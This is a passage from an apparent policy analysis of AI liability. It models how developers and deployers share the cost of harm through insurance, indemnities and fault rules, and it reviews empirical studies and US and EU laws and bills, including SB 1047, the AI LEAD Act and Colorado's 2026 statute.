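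That is a very large effect to attribute to one motive. New firms enter an industry for many reasons, so a count of them doesn't show that large companies gave them the dangerous work. A later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared accidental pollution releases across American states as they adopted different liability laws. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown.

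Oil shipping provides a clearer test. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The next year Congress raised the federal limits on liability for spills and let states set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states set no limit on liability. Many observers expected the big oil companies to hand their shipping to owners who had a single ageing tanker and no other assets to lose. One entrepreneur offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and take on the liability, for 10 cents a barrel.

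Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, tested the prediction using US Army Corps of Engineers records for 1982 to 1996. He followed roughly the 20 largest oil companies and measured their share of the crude oil that ships and barges carried between American ports.

| Year | Crude oil the large companies carried (million tons) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 27.9% |
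| 1989 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
| 1993 | 99.4 | 67.4% |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

The large companies did the opposite of what observers expected. Brooks explains this with a numerical model. A large firm can do a risky job itself or hire a supplier that can pay only half of the 1,000 in damage an accident would cause. If the large firm never has to pay the rest, hiring the supplier gives the two firms a joint profit of 86, against 79 for doing the job in-house. But the supplier is less careful, so once the large firm has more than a 70% chance of having to pay what the supplier can't, it does better to do the job itself. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%.

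Oil companies had good reason to fear claims over spills from contractors' ships. Some states made the owner of the cargo liable, and courts could hold a company responsible for a contractor it controlled. Such a spill could also hurt the company's reputation. Larger liability therefore made it more expensive to hire careless contractors.

The figures are weaker evidence against the use of thinly funded companies than they look. Brooks counted the oil companies' shipping subsidiaries as part of the parent, and he reports that many companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries after 1990, often under unrelated names. Exxon's became Sea-River, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. The data show that the large companies kept control of their shipping, but not how much money was available to pay for harm from each ship. The share also more than doubled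 in the year the law passed, which is remarkably fast for an industry that depends on ships. A later dissertation, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, argues that economic models of liability leave out many important parts of oil spill law.

Even so, the two studies are reasonably consistent. A company gains by giving hazardous work to a poor firm when victims can claim only from that firm, but it gains much less when they can also claim from the company. An AI developer that stays liable for harm caused by its deployers therefore gains little by choosing deployers too poor to pay damages.

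### Why poor firms don't insure, and what AI policies leave out

Insurance could let a poor deployer pay for the harm it causes, but the deployer has little reason to buy it. Full cover for the untested agent would cost at least $5 million a year, the expected harm. Without insurance, fires cost the deployer an average of $500,000 a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that now fall on the neighbour. Shavell showed that a firm that cares only about its average profit will never buy such a policy, and that a more cautious firm will buy it only if it has enough assets to protect.

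Even a deployer with insurance may not be covered for harm from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, a 2026 law review article by Henson, examines four kinds of policy that American businesses commonly hold: general liability, businessowners', errors and omissions, and cyber. They typically don't cover mental and emotional harm, they narrowly define the event that triggers cover, and they exclude intentional and sexual misconduct. The families now suing chatbot companies allege much harm of this kind. Henson expects demand for specialised policies to grow as courts let more of these cases proceed, but thinks the scope and price of these policies are still uncertain.

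*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, warns that cyber and technology policies with broad or outdated wording may also cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. An insurer that notices this has an obvious reason to exclude those losses at the next renewal.

Suppose the deployer with $10 million also has a $60 million insurance policy, so it can pay the neighbour up to $70 million after a fire. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion, the neighbour can collect only $10 million from the deployer. Any further compensation has to come from the developer, so such exclusions make a direct claim against the developer more valuable. Even without an exclusion, the neighbour may not be able to collect the full policy limit, because in some policies the insurer deducts legal costs from it. If those costs were $15 million, $45 million of the $60 million would be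 left for the neighbour.

Insurers have difficulty with these risks. The memo notes that they have few past losses to learn from and that models change quickly. They often rely on rough measures such as a customer's revenue and industry, so a careful developer and a careless one may pay the same premium. Many customers also depend on the same model, so their losses can happen together, which is rare with house fires. One bad update to an agent could start 200 factory fires in a week, with $20 billion in claims. The memo cites CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which disrupted about 8.5 million Windows devices. One firm thought it could cost insurers up to $1.5 billion.

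### Compulsory insurance, minimum assets and developer liability

Most American states make car owners buy liability insurance, and a legislature could require the same of AI deployers. It could also require a minimum level of assets, or make the developer pay whatever the deployer can't. If the developer is solvent, the results for the $10 million deployer would be as follows.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | Neighbour receives after a fire | Main drawback |
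|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone is liable | No | $10m | Most of the harm goes unpaid |
| Full insurance, with a lower premium for tested models | Yes | $100m | Insurers must be able to judge the tests |
| Full insurance, with the same premium for all models | No | $100m | Fires stay frequent |
| Minimum assets of $100m | Yes, for deployers that qualify | $100m | The $10m deployer must leave the market |
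| Developer pays the shortfall | Yes | $100m | Deployers may be careless and prices may rise |

One advantage of compulsory insurance in both versions is that the deployer has to pay a premium that reflects the harm, so it won't use an agent that earns $1 million a year and burns down $5 million of property. Whether insurance also makes the agent safer depends on what the insurer can observe. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell 2005) finds that a duty to insure tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

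Full insurance at a fixed premium weakens a deployer's incentive to take care. Suppose a $300,000 cut-off would reduce the annual risk from 5% to 1%. An uninsured deployer with $10 million at stake would buy it, because it would reduce expected losses by $400,000 a year, but a fully insured deployer with a fixed premium would not. Insurers can reduce the problem by making customers bear part of each loss, though a poor deployer can't bear a large part. They can also send inspectors, who can check fairly easily that a cut-off is in place but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's tests were any good. Compulsory insurance therefore seems better suited to the deployer's precautions than to the developer's.

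Minimum asset requirements are simple to check but crude. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out owners who would gladly have paid the $100,000. In the running example, the tests are worth buying once a deployer has a little over $50 million in assets. A minimum at that level would be enough for safety, but the neighbour would recover only about half the loss.

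Safety regulation could require the tests however few assets the deployer has. Shavell objects that a regulator may not know which precautions to demand, and that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it may keep using an agent whose risks outweigh its benefits.

Making the developer pay the shortfall puts the cost on the firm that knows the model best and can test it once for all its customers. Hay and Spier describe manufacturer liability as selling the product bundled with an insurance policy. Unlike a separate insurer, the manufacturer can make the product safer itself. Requiring deployers to hold modest insurance would complement the developer's liability, since an insurer could inspect the cut-off and charge more if it was missing. A $20 million policy would leave the developer liable for up to $80 million of the harm from each fire, so testing would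 still save it $3.2 million a year.

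## What shifting liability does to the developer's safety work

A deployer that indemnifies its developer becomes the developer's insurer. In return, the developer gives something up, usually by charging less for the model. This creates moral hazard, because a developer that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. We can gauge this danger by first assuming that both firms know how likely the model is to cause a fire and can pay for the damage.

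### An indemnity as an insurance policy

The two firms can copy most of the ways insurers limit moral hazard, such as leaving part of every loss with the policyholder. If the deployer reimburses only 40% of each fire, the developer still bears $60 million. Its $2 million tests then reduce its expected losses by $2.4 million, so it runs them. If the deployer reimburses 60%, the tests reduce those losses by only $1.6 million, less than they cost, so the developer drops them.

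Safety work usually has many steps, and a developer with a partial indemnity drops the last ones first. Suppose a second round of testing would cost $300,000 a year and cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%, preventing $400,000 of expected harm. A developer that bears the whole loss will run the second round, but one that bears 60% would save only $240,000, so it stops after the first.

A deployer that indemnifies the developer can demand a larger discount for an untested model, but only if it can tell which models the developer has tested. If it can't, it can make the indemnity conditional on testing, much as a fire insurer may refuse to pay if the owner switched off the sprinklers. The indemnity might apply only if, after an accident, the developer can produce records of certain tests. The deployer then doesn't have to inspect anything beforehand.

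Such a condition can work even if investigators sometimes fail to discover skipped tests. Skipping the tests saves the developer $2 million a year and would cost it an expected $5 million a year if investigators always found out. If they would find out after more than 40% of fires, the expected cost exceeds $2 million, so the developer runs the tests. But the contract has to name the tests, and much of what makes a model safe, such as the choice of training data, is hard to describe in a contract and harder to prove later.

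Developers sometimes give indemnities too, and these can strengthen their safety work. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI software. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement. But customers then have less reason to check the output themselves.

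### Harm that both firms can prevent

In the earlier example, the temperature cut-off made the developer's tests unnecessary, but often both firms need to take precautions. Suppose the deployer can pay a supervisor $500,000 a year to watch the agent and stop dangerous commands. An untested agent sends so many of these commands that the supervisor prevents only one fire in five, but a tested agent sends few enough that the supervisor prevents four in five.

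| Precautions | Yearly risk | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $0 | $5m | $5m |
| Supervision only | 4% | $0.5m | $4m | $4.5m |
| Testing only | 1% | $2m | $1m | $3m |
| Both | 0.2% | $2.5m | $0.2m | $2.7m |

The developer should test and the deployer should supervise. But suppose neither can check what the other does, so their contract splits the loss by a fixed percentage. With supervision in place, testing prevents $3.8 million of expected harm, so the developer will pay $2 million for testing only if it bears at least 53% of the loss. With testing in place, supervision prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so the deployer will pay $500,000 for supervision only if it bears at least 62.5%.

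Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split produces both precautions. If the developer bears 60%, it tests but the deployer doesn't supervise. If the developer bears 40%, the deployer supervises an untested agent, at a total cost of $4.5 million.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, give a general version. Suppose the chance of harm p depends on the firms' combined spending C, and the harm is X. Spending is efficient when the last euro prevents one euro of expected harm:

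−p′(C) × X = 1

Here −p′(C) is the fall in the chance of harm from one more euro. If each firm pays half the loss, it stops spending earlier, when the last euro still prevents two euros of harm:

−p′(C) × X/2 = 1

When one firm's precautions can replace the other's, the simplest solution is to make one firm liable for the whole loss by default and let the two shift that liability by contract if the other can prevent the harm more cheaply.

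Contracts help less when the system is safe only if both firms are careful. Buiten and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs both reliable sensors and working software. A firm that expects its partner to be careless has no reason to spend anything on safety, because its own care won't prevent the accident. If one firm is initially liable for the whole loss and passes part of it to its partner, it weakens its own incentive to be careful by the same amount.

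When courts can't tell which firm was careless, the remedy is to charge each firm for all the extra harm that carelessness causes, instead of splitting it between them. Suppose carelessness by either firm raises the risk of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%, adding €20,000 of expected harm. If each firm must pay €400,000 for an accident that happens when the risk was 5%, a careless firm expects to pay 5% of €400,000, which is also €20,000. Both firms then have the full incentive to be careful, even though the victim receives only €800,000 of the €1 million loss. The practical problem is that a court would have to know both probabilities.

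A rule based on fault needs less information if courts can see what each firm did. Suppose that after a fire, if only one firm was careless, it pays the whole $100 million, and otherwise each firm pays half. Each firm's yearly cost, including the cost of its own precautions, is then as follows.

| Developer | Deployer | Developer's cost | Deployer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Supervises | $2.1m | $0.6m |
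| Tests | Doesn't supervise | $2m | $1m |
| Doesn't test | Supervises | $4m | $0.5m |
| Doesn't test | Doesn't supervise | $2.5m | $2.5m |

Testing costs the developer less than not testing, whatever the deployer does. Once the deployer expects the developer to test, supervising also costs the deployer less than not supervising. The rule leads both firms to take care, which a fixed split fails to do, because each firm can avoid most of its liability by being careful.

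Courts can get the same result by examining only one firm. The developer could pay for every fire unless the deployer had failed to supervise, in which case the deployer would pay. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) explain in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that either this kind of strict liability or ordinary negligence can make everyone take the right care if courts set the standard correctly.

An indemnity that applies regardless of fault undoes all this, because the developer pays nothing after a fire even if it skipped the tests. A law could void such an indemnity only to the extent that it covers the developer's own carelessness. The firms could still agree on who pays when both have been careful.

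### When an expert can catch the AI's mistakes

De Chiara and colleagues study a case in which the developer's care is hidden and the user can check the output. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment is worth V to her. With probability q it harms the patient, who loses H, and the expert loses d through damage to her reputation.

A user can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability ρ the system is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time, so its answer is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The user can then check the recommendation at cost k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can pay to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but the user can't see whether it has.

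If the expert is liable for harm, she checks the AI and chooses treatments exactly as she should, given how reliable it is. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because the expert won't pay extra for an improvement she can't see and the developer doesn't pay for mistakes.

A developer that is liable when a user follows a harmful recommendation has a reason to invest in reliability. If the user doesn't check the recommendation, one more unit of reliability reduces the developer's expected damages by qH/2, because a hallucinating system approves a harmful treatment half the time. If she checks, the reduction is only (1 − m)qH/2, because she would have caught most of the mistakes anyway. With the paper's illustrative values (q = 0.3, H = 20 and m = 0.8), the reductions are 3 and 0.6, so her checking removes four-fifths of the developer's incentive.

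Developer liability also changes how the expert behaves. She may stop checking and recommend risky treatments too readily, since the developer will pay. If her reputation matters a great deal to her, she may instead become too cautious and not use the AI at all, because she knows she won't check and fears the embarrassment of a mistake.

The choice is between an AI that is checked more carefully and one that is more accurate. The paper compares them using V = 4, d = 4 and k = 0.2, and assumes that accuracy costs more to improve as the baseline rises. Its formulas give the following results, where the combined gain is what the expert and the developer make together after fully compensating patients.

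| Baseline reliability | Does a liable expert check? | Combined gain if the expert is liable | Reliability if the developer is liable | Combined gain if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 0.50 | 48% | 0.23 |
| 50% | Yes | 1.12 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Yes | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | No | 2.36 | 98% | 2.60 |

Expert liability is better when the baseline is below about 65%, because the AI makes so many mistakes that human checking is worth more than the developer's investment. Above about 89%, even a liable expert doesn't check, so making her liable only loses the developer's investment.

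This is why the best rule can change as AI improves. If the harm were ten times as large, a liable expert would keep checking until the AI was about 99% reliable, but a liable developer would also have ten times as much reason to improve it. For activities safe enough that the expert would go ahead without advice, developer liability is always better, because the expert behaves the same way under both rules.

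De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the expert liable unless she checked, and the developer liable if she did. This rule removes most of the remaining case for expert liability, but experts check too often to avoid being liable. And once the AI is so reliable that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing. A negligence rule could avoid both problems by requiring a check only where it is worth the effort. An expert who reasonably skipped the check would not be negligent, so the developer would be liable.

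The result depends heavily on the developer's investment being hidden. If experts could see it, they would pay for it, and making the experts liable would produce the ideal outcome, as in Hay and Spier's analysis of lawnmower owners. Real customers can partly judge the investment from benchmark scores, and they can switch suppliers after a bad year, whereas the model has a single developer and a single sale. Developers without liability therefore probably invest more than the model predicts, though still too little in qualities that benchmarks miss.

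Because the best rule changes, there is also reason not to fix by statute how firms divide liability. If deployers are liable by default, a developer whose model has become reliable enough can offer them an indemnity, and both sides gain. A mandatory rule would stay in place until the legislature amended it. De Chiara and colleagues leave such contracts out of their model and doubt that the contracts would work well, partly because it is hard to prove whether somebody checked.

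### Care and the amount of use

Li and colleagues also consider how much each firm uses the system, which the hallucination model leaves out. A careful factory can still run the agent on jobs where the remaining risk outweighs the benefit. A firm has a reason to use the system less only if it pays for the accidents that happen even when firms are careful, and no liability rule makes both sides pay for those accidents in full.

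They would put this remaining cost on developers, which know most about their systems and can spread losses through their prices. They would treat "backend operators", such as cloud and navigation services, the same way, because a failure there can bring down the whole system. Businesses and people who deploy the AI would be liable only for negligence, unless the use could cause severe harm and they had considerable control over it.

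Pricing can solve part of the problem. Suppose a tested agent runs for 8,000 hours a year and causes $1 million of expected harm. If the developer is liable and adds $125 to its hourly price, the factory pays for the risk of each extra hour. Many developers already charge by use, so they could easily add the surcharge. But it only works properly if the developer can charge more for riskier uses, such as running a furnace, than for safer ones, such as sorting emails.

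Buiten and colleagues think it would be excessive to make developers pay for every harm that an autonomous system causes, because other people enjoy many of the system's benefits. For example, if AI diagnosis is better than a doctor's, patients lose when liability keeps it off the market.

They also expect developers to adapt their products to the rule. If the law were stricter for fully autonomous systems, developers would stop calling them fully autonomous and write long manuals telling users when to intervene. This is a weakness of rules that depend on the user's duty to supervise. A developer could require a human to approve every command, knowing that nobody can read 500 an hour, and then blame the deployer for any resulting harm. Courts would have to ask whether the supervision was realistic.

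### Evidence from childbirth

American childbirth offers some evidence on what happens when the law changes how defendants share a loss. A doctor and a hospital can both contribute to an injury during a birth. Many states limited joint and several liability so that only a defendant at least 50% responsible for the injury could owe the patient the full amount.

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed one or more of their laws on injury claims. Using a 10% sample of births in those states, they compared births before and after each change, allowing for differences between counties and separate trends in each state. They also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering.

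| Change in the law | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on joint and several liability | Down about 7% | Down about 13% |
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | Up about 5% | Up about 6% |

Currie and MacLeod explain the first row by saying that doctors became more accountable for their own mistakes and less accountable for other people's. Caps on damages made doctors less accountable for their own mistakes by reducing what they could owe, so they performed more caesareans, which paid about twice as much as normal births.

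In support of this reading, the laws had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby lying feet first. Most of the laws also covered injury claims of every kind, so legislatures were probably not reacting to trends in childbirth. The finding on caps and complications weakens when the sample leaves out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. None of the changes affected the newborns' scores on a standard health test.

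Another study, *What's the Rush?*, looked at 665,491 births in the 37th and 38th weeks of pregnancy. Doctors were less likely to induce labour early in states where each defendant paid only its own share, and more likely in states with caps. These are associations across states, so they are weaker evidence than a study of changes in the law.

These results count against the view that firms will bargain their way around any rule. Doctors and hospitals deal with each other constantly, and a defendant who paid too much could already seek a contribution from the other. Limiting joint and several liability should have changed nothing if bargaining had been free and complete, but it changed a good deal, which suggests that the allocation of liability between AI firms also matters in practice.

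The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Doctors' insurance covered nearly all their claims, and their premiums didn't depend on their own records. Currie and MacLeod think doctors mainly feared the lawsuit itself and the harm to their reputations, because a national database records every malpractice payment. A developer and a deployer disputing $50 million have a much stronger financial reason to write a careful contract and enforce it.

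Letting the neighbour collect everything from either firm protects the neighbour if one firm is bankrupt, but the findings also show that it can weaken the link between how careful a firm is and how much it pays. Weakening the neighbour's claim would be a poor remedy when many deployers have little money, so it would be better to keep the full claim and make it easier for the firm that paid to recover from the one at fault.

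### When suppliers stop selling

Liability can also lead a supplier to leave a market instead of making its product safer. In the early 1990s, after a maker of medical implants went bankrupt, injured patients who couldn't collect from it sued the companies that had supplied its plastics.

On 15 January 1993 the chemical company DuPont wrote to its customers to announce a new policy on materials for implants. In the letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. An implant maker could lose its supplier even if it was careful and solvent.

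*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares the change in implant innovation after the lawsuits with the change in technologies that the lawsuits didn't affect. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly. The decline was therefore concentrated among the suppliers' customers, probably because implants were a small part of the market for these polymers.

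A developer of a general-purpose model could make the same calculation. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a small hospital and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 million claim over the hospital's use of the model. The expected claim is $100,000 a year, so the developer needs at least $50,000 more a year from the hospital to keep selling. If the hospital can't pay, the developer will forbid medical use in its terms, and hospitals might then lose access to a model that would have saved lives.

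The comparison has an important limit, because a plastics company can do little to make someone else's implant safer, so its main way to reduce its risk was to leave the market. An AI developer can instead retrain or test its model, and those precautions also help its other customers. A fall in innovation can also be desirable if the lost products would have done more harm than good, and counting new implants doesn't show how many of the missing ones would have been harmful on balance.

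Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, suggests that lawsuits against device makers themselves have more mixed effects. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but they didn't patent less, and they seem to have developed safer devices. Their position is closer to that of an AI developer sued over its own model. The findings support allowing lawsuits against the firm that can fix the problem more than lawsuits against every supplier in the chain.

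### Whether liability adds to markets and regulation

All this assumes that developers would neglect safety without liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that the makers of many widely sold products would. A company that injures its customers loses sales, and regulators often require safety measures anyway. Victims often have their own insurance, and getting one dollar to them through the courts takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses.

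The running example shows that their argument depends on whether the developer would test without liability. Suppose each fire leads to $100 million in legal expenses. If the developer wouldn't test without liability, the total cost is $5 million a year without it and $4 million with it ($2 million for the tests, $1 million for the remaining fires and $1 million for lawyers), so liability is worth having. If a regulator already makes the developer test, the total cost without liability is only $3 million a year, and lawsuits add $1 million with compensation as the only benefit.

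In their reply, "The Easy Case for Products Liability Law", Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that a lack of evidence that liability improves safety is not evidence that it has no effect. They also regard tort law as a way for injured people to hold a wrongdoer to account, which insurance payouts and regulatory fines don't let them do. Someone who puts little value on holding wrongdoers to account this way will find the legal expenses harder to justify.

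Their objection about safety is reasonable. Liability rules usually cover a whole state or country at once, so it is hard to find similar products they don't cover. Currie and MacLeod did find an effect where the rules changed at different times, but they studied medical care, not products.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts biased against unfamiliar risks will discourage new products that create them, even when those products are safer than the ones they replace. If an AI agent causes one fire where human operators used to cause two, a jury will see only the agent's fire. A negligence standard that compared the agent with the people it replaced would help.

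Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak, and both seem weak for much of the harm AI could do. Customers can't see most of a developer's safety work, and the disclosure laws in California and New York deal only with catastrophes.

Their argument is also about harm to a product's own customers, who can switch to another seller. The neighbour buys nothing from either firm, so if the neighbour couldn't sue, a developer that skipped the tests would lose no sales until the fires hurt its customers too.

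## How laws stop parties contracting out, and how firms get round them

Even when the neighbour can sue the developer, the developer bears the final cost only if the law also voids any contract terms that would shift that cost to someone else. Waivers, liability caps and indemnities work differently, so a statute that voids one may leave the others in force.

The narrowest bans, such as Article 15 of the European Union's product liability directive, protect only the injured person's claim. A deployer's promise to reimburse the developer remains valid. This suits a legislature that wants to guarantee compensation and trusts solvent firms to arrange testing between themselves.

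### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

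Section 22606(c) would have voided any term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of liability for violating the Act. It would also have voided any term that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for the right to use the developer's products, such as a clause requiring a deployer to indemnify the developer.

The wording about access still allowed useful contracts. Developers could have bought insurance, because an insurer covers them in return for a premium, not access. A data supplier could also have promised, for a higher fee, to pay for harm caused by faulty data.

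The ban covered only liability under the Act, which the state's Attorney General would have enforced. The neighbour's ordinary negligence claim comes from other law, so an indemnity for that claim might still have been valid. The $100 million fire would also have been well below the $500 million threshold.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Section 201 would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving any right, ruling out any forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limiting liability for harm the product causes. The same ban would apply to the terms and conditions that developers and deployers write for users.

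Because "unreasonably" applies only to limits on liability, a complete waiver would be unenforceable, but a cap might be enforceable. A court would probably accept a $60 million cap more readily than a $1 million one, but the bill contains no test of reasonableness. The firms would learn whether their cap was valid only after a fire, so they would find it hard to agree on a price for it.

Section 201 doesn't mention indemnities. Suppose a solvent developer pays the neighbour $100 million and asks the deployer to reimburse it. On a literal reading the indemnity is valid, because nobody has waived the neighbour's claim and the developer was liable in full. The deployer could argue that a developer that recovers every dollar has in effect limited its liability to zero. The literal reading seems stronger, because a drafter can easily add a ban on shifting liability, as SB 1047 shows, and the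 sponsors' summary of section 201, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, doesn't mention indemnities either.

Under an exception in section 302, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer may then seek indemnification from the developer, including its legal costs. A contract term giving up that claim would waive a right under the Act, so section 201 would make the term unenforceable. A deployer's promise to indemnify the developer would cancel the same right, so a court would probably refuse to enforce that too.

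This right of recourse is worth little if the developer is insolvent. If the developer's creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar, a deployer that pays the neighbour $100 million recovers $10 million and loses $90 million. The rule is Hay and Spier's residual liability in reverse, with the deployer covering what the developer can't pay. It gives deployers a reason to check a developer's finances, and it may steer them away from start-ups and foreign developers that lack insurance.

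If the developer can pay, the court must dismiss the deployer on request unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer that merely neglected its temperature cut-off would owe nothing under the bill, though state law might still make it liable. An indemnity could then be the deployer's main financial reason to maintain the cut-off, which is an argument against reading section 201 as a ban on such indemnities.

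When both firms contributed to the harm, section 302 makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. This wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability normally lets the neighbour collect the whole $100 million from either firm. If the bill instead makes a developer that caused 60% of the harm liable for only $60 million, and the deployer has only $10 million, the neighbour cannot recover the remaining $30 million.

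Section 301 lets the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, including over a term that section 201 forbids. It doesn't list businesses, so probably neither the deployer nor a company that owned the factory next door could bring a claim under the bill. The omission is odd, because the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer" and the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies. But that definition covers only those who bring an action under section 301, so it doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

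A business could still use section 201 as a defence. If the deployer sought a contribution from the developer under state law and the developer relied on a waiver, the deployer could argue that the waiver was unenforceable under section 201.

### Building sites and oilfields

American states have restricted similar bargains between businesses for decades. Most have an anti-indemnity statute for construction, which limits a general contractor's ability to make subcontractors pay for accidents the contractor caused. Some void an indemnity only if the party receiving it was solely at fault, while others void it whenever it covers that party's own share of the fault.

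The choice between the two kinds of statute would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% at fault for the fire and the deployer 40%. Under a statute limited to sole fault, the deployer's full indemnity is valid and the developer ultimately pays nothing. Under the broader kind, the developer must bear its own $60 million. Testing then saves it $2.4 million a year, so it pays for the tests.

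A 1973 Texas statute for oil and gas wells voids many agreements to indemnify a firm for its own negligence, but exempts those backed by insurance. If two firms indemnify each other, their promises are valid up to the amount of insurance each has agreed to carry for the other. If only one firm gives an indemnity, the required insurance can't exceed $500,000. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that carelessly caused a $100 million fire would bear at least $99.5 million of the loss, even if its customer had given it a one-way indemnity.

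Louisiana's 1981 statute applies to deaths and injuries, and it also voids terms that require a contractor's insurer to cover the oil company. A federal appeals court has allowed this coverage if the oil company pays the premium itself. The oil company then bears the cost of its own risk, which was the statute's purpose, and can still get insurance cheaply through the contractor.

Legislatures were more worried about large firms imposing unfavourable terms on small ones than about ignorance of the risks. Ignorance can't be the main reason for these laws, because oil companies and drilling contractors generally know the dangers of their work. Schwartz and Scott's reply applies here too, because a large firm that can't demand an indemnity can try to pay its contractors less.

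### Colorado's ban and the bills before Congress

At least one American AI law voids some indemnities. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), or SB 26-189, voids terms between developers and deployers that indemnify a firm for damages resulting from its own part in unlawful discrimination. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It became law in May and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

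Suppose an employer's screening tool rejects older applicants, who sue and win $1 million. A court finds the tool's developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. Even if the employer had promised to reimburse the developer, that promise is void, and the developer bears $700,000. Both firms may still claim on insurance, and their other commercial terms are unaffected.

The ban also covers terms that have "the effect of" an indemnity. That might include a licence fee that rises by $700,000 after a judgment, or even a liability cap. If the applicants collected the whole judgment from the employer and a cap limited the employer's claim against the developer to $100,000, the developer would avoid paying $600,000 of its share. But a court could treat an ordinary cap as one of the commercial terms that the law leaves alone.

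Colorado lets a developer keep its indemnity for uses it did not intend, market or agree to, provided it has given deployers the required documentation. The documentation must include the tool's intended uses, its known risks and limitations, and instructions for monitoring it. This exception is close to the earlier proposal that a waiver should be valid only after disclosure, although Colorado does not expressly require test results.

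Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises companies to check their AI contracts before January and negotiate replacements for terms that may be void. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date their duties take effect. Colorado's Attorney General has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". That offer wouldn't protect an indemnity, because a firm can ask a court to treat the term as void without the Attorney General's help.

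Colorado legislators had earlier considered the opposite technique. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a special-session bill, would have made AI contractors indemnify public bodies for the contractors' own violations. If a contract mainly for AI products left out the indemnity, the law would have treated the contract as including it.

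The version of New York's RAISE Act in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) has no clause voiding waivers or indemnities and gives injured people no new right to sue. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

Senators Peter Welch and Angus King backed the AI LEAD Act in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. But Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

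Members of Congress proposed two more liability bills in October. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act aims to help third parties bring claims against developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Both could increase the total that injured people can collect, which affects testing even if the firms can still divide the cost among themselves.

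| Law or bill | Can the injured person's claim be waived? | Can a deployer indemnify the developer? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 15 | No | Yes | Applies to products marketed after 8 December |
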